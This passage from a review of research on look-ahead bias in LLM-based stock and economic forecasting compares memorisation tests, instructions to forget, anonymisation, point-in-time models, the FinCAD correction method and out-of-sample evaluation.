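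The recall score probably measures confidence more than accurate memory. On 23% of the days with headlines, the model's confidence that it recalled the direction was at least 95%. Yet a one-standard-deviation increase in the remembered direction predicted a return 0.127 points higher, which is about 3% of a standard deviation of returns, so the correlation is roughly 0.03. Kodak is a rare case, and most of the confident answers must be close to guesses. A correlation this small can still produce a high Sharpe ratio when a strategy bets on hundreds of stocks.

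Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found a similar gap in the same model, Llama-3.3-70B. They asked it multiple-choice questions about dated US facts, such as inflation rates and share prices. Its accuracy fell to chance for facts dated after mid-2021, but it kept choosing answers that claimed knowledge for facts dated up to early 2023. Gao and colleagues' recall score stays well above zero until the end of 2023, so it seems to follow the model's claims of knowledge more closely than its accuracy.

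Jingyu He (2026), in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, raises two further objections. Recall scores are probably highest for large companies and in crises, when headlines may also move prices more, so $c$ could be positive without any leak. The test can also miss a complete leak. If the model remembers some outcomes perfectly, its forecasts equal the returns in those cases, and the slope of returns on forecasts is 1. If its other forecasts are leak-free and unbiased, their slope is also 1, so $c$ is zero. The June 2026 version of the paper accordingly states that the test works only if the slope rises with recall.

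### Before and after the cutoff

Another approach is to run the same trading system on both sides of the cutoff. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents this way, all running on GPT-4o and trading Nasdaq-100 stocks. It compared two half-years in which the market rose by almost the same amount, 13.8% in the middle of 2021 and 13.4% in late 2024. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower in the second period, and their total returns 50% to 72% lower.

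Benhenda (2026), in *Look-Ahead-Bench*, used a similar design with five large technology stocks. The table shows each strategy's return minus the return from buying and holding the five stocks, in percentage points:

| Strategy | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 19.3 | 4.0 | −15.3 |
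| DeepSeek 3.2 | 20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large, text up to January 2020 | 6.0 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Three-month momentum rule | 8.0 | 5.8 | −2.2 |
| Three-month reversal rule | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random positions | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

Random positions cannot benefit from memorisation, yet their performance fell by 10 points between the two periods. Much of the models' decline could therefore come from the change in the market, even though holding the stocks earned about 25% in both half-years. A Sharpe ratio measured over half a year also has a standard error of about 1.4, so neither study can estimate the size of the leak precisely. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that a fall in performance after the cutoff is not enough to establish memorisation.

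Language models can also perform better after their training cutoffs than before them. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) had eleven small language models trade an S&P 500 fund. Eight had a higher Sharpe ratio in 2025, after all their cutoffs, than in 2010 to 2020.

*Profit Mirage* tests the effect of leakage more directly by putting the outcomes into the training data. The researchers trained two small models further on stock data from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On data that neither had seen, accuracy fell by about a fifth. Memorised outcomes can therefore inflate a backtest, although ordinary pretraining covers any one stock much more thinly.

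In another test, they altered the news, prices and indicators in the prompts, and the agents still gave the same prediction 69% to 82% of the time. This is consistent with memorisation, but an agent that habitually recommends buying would also rarely change its answer. The test would be more convincing if they had also measured how often predictions stayed the same for dates after the training cutoff.

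### Telling the model to forget

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only information from before 2011 and asked whether US growth in each quarter was above 2.5%. With the instruction in the system prompt, the model was right for 97.6% of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the later ones. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, though there were just a handful of them. When they repeated the instruction in the question itself, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters, leaving few forecasts to backtest.

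Qian and colleagues tested whether a model can report what it remembers. GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the facts that count towards their knowledge score, where guessing would be right about 27% of the time, but it claimed to know the answer to only 38% of the full set. Within the period covered by its knowledge, it was right on 75% of the facts it claimed not to know. Telling it to answer as of an earlier date cut its claims of knowledge from 39% to 1% but barely changed its accuracy. A researcher who kept only the answers that the model presented as predictions would therefore keep most of the leakage.

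### Hiding names and dates

Anonymising the text removes the cues that recall depends on. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, replaced the company names in headlines and had GPT-3.5 judge the news again. Contrary to their expectation, the returns of the long-short strategy rose, most of all for large companies. They attribute this to a "distraction effect", in which information about a company from the model's training interferes with its assessment of the headline. Recall may still have been present, because the experiment measures only the combined effect of recall and distraction.

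Removing identifying details often fails to hide the company in longer texts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, dates and numbers from the opening statements of earnings calls, and GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It named the right company in 66% of calls by large companies and 31% of those by small ones. The model did much worse on single headlines. For the largest tenth of companies, it was right 7.5% of the time, which is five times the rate of random guessing, but a rule that always named the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time.

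Short texts are easier to anonymise, but anonymising also removes information that a forecaster could legitimately use, such as the company's size and recent results. In Li, Wang and Ma's test with eleven models, it made the backtest a worse guide to which models would do well in 2025. The rank correlation between the models' results in the two periods fell from 0.78 to 0.55.

### Models that have not read the future

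A point-in-time language model avoids look-ahead leakage because its training text ends before the test period begins. *Time Machine GPT* (Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, 2024) presented an early series of such models. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes another series, in which the model for each year from 2000 onwards starts from the previous year's model and continues training on that year's text. A researcher can switch models as the backtest moves forward, as in a walk-forward test, and cover more than two decades.

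The date stamps on the training text have to be right. A web page dated 2005 but edited in 2010 would expose the model to later information. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) checks for this by asking each model who won various US presidential elections. The model trained on text up to 1999 correctly named Bill Clinton for 1992 and got all five of the later elections in the test wrong.

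Point-in-time models are lower in quality because far less dated text exists from before 2000 than from today, and training a new model for every year is expensive. Qian and colleagues tested three families of these models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the Llama model. Their accuracy on dated facts was between 25% and 30% both before and after their cutoffs, which is no better than guessing. They may still be able to judge the tone of a headline, and the language models in the yearly series did better on standard language tests than FinBERT, a model built for financial text. But poor backtest results from such a model are little evidence of what a much larger one could have done.

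Larger models of this kind are appearing. Gao and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Kelly, Malamud, Schwab and Xu that has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion words and word fragments of dated text. The largest of the commercial Pitinf models in Benhenda's table has more than 500 billion parameters. The Pitinf models' results barely changed between the two periods, as one would expect if both periods came after the models' training cutoff. But outsiders can't inspect the training text, so users have to rely on the seller's word or on memory tests.

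### Subtracting the memory

Li, Wang and Ma keep the ordinary model and try to remove its memory while it writes the answer. Their method, FinCAD, runs two prompts side by side. One contains the financial data for the decision. The other contains only the stock, the date and an instruction that the researchers optimised to bring out remembered price movements. Before choosing each word, the program combines the two sets of scores:

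$$\text{adjusted score} = (1+\alpha)\,\text{score with data} - \alpha\,\text{score from memory}.$$

Suppose the data prompt gives "buy" a score of 2 and "sell" a score of 1, which means a 73% probability of buying. If the memory prompt gives them 3 and 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5 and the probability of buying drops to 50%. FinCAD raises $\alpha$ on dates when the model is unusually confident about a stock and sets it to zero on other dates.

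The tests covered five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and five famous technology stocks. For Qwen2.5-14B, FinCAD cut the final value of the 2010–2020 portfolios by 45% on average, and by 78% for NVIDIA. In 2025, after the model's training cutoff, FinCAD left three of the five portfolios unchanged and raised the other two slightly.

Lower returns are only weak evidence that the method removed memory. Even before the correction, Qwen's portfolios were worth less than holding each of the five stocks. These stocks rose enormously, so almost anything that made a long-only trader buy less would have reduced returns. The increase in the rank correlation between the models' Sharpe ratios in the two periods, from 0.78 to 0.85, is better evidence, although it rests on eleven models and a single later year.

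FinCAD also deliberately leaves general hindsight in place. It does not subtract a steady belief such as "NVIDIA is a strong company", which the researchers consider legitimate reasoning. In a backtest that starts in 2010, that belief is partly knowledge of what happened later.

The method's effect on average accuracy across five general tests ranged from a gain of 2.2 percentage points to a loss of 4.3, and one model lost 21 points on school mathematics. The method also needs the model's internal word scores, which many commercial services do not provide in full, and nobody has shown that it works on the largest models.

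### What survives the cutoff?

Testing only on later dates removes the leak without changing the model, and some predictive power survives. In Gao and colleagues' sample of 7,568 headlines from 2024, after Llama's cutoff, one step in the headline signal predicted a next-day return 0.44 percentage points higher, with a t-statistic of 6.47. That is twice the effect in the years the model had read about. They built this exercise on a 2023 study by Lopez-Lira and Tang, which also found that a language model's reading of headlines predicted returns after its cutoff. The signal from earnings calls still predicted investment spending too, though its effect was less than half as large as before. (Part of that drop may come from a change in the statistical controls.)

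These results are hard to explain by recall, since the model's recall scores for 2024 were practically zero. They show that a language model can extract useful information from news. But the figures are before trading costs, and a strategy that trades on each day's headlines has high turnover, so they do not give the Sharpe ratio an investor could have earned.

A model's knowledge doesn't always end at its stated cutoff. Qian and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's knowledge ended before its stated cutoff, so relying on that date excludes usable years from a backtest but doesn't cause leakage. DeepSeek-V3.2 has no published cutoff, and they found that its knowledge extended to the third quarter of 2024. Benhenda's second period starts in July 2024, so it may not have been fully out-of-sample for that model.

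The main drawback of testing a model only on data from after its training cutoff is the short sample. Confirming a true Sharpe ratio of 1 with a t-statistic of 2 takes about four years of returns, and most models are much newer than that. Xu and colleagues could work out the test length for ten studies that used real market prices, and eight of those had no continuous test as long as a year. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn against the common compromise of reporting a long backtest from before the cutoff and adding a short later sample as a check. A small later sample can't distinguish real skill from a large leak.

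A test on past dates after the cutoff is also open to snooping, because the researcher can see the results and rewrite the prompt. An agent with web access could look up the outcomes. Live evaluation prevents both, because the outcomes do not exist yet and cannot appear in pretraining text or search results. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) takes this approach to economic indicators, collecting the models' estimates before the official figures come out. But a live record builds up only in real time, and each new version of the model needs a new one.
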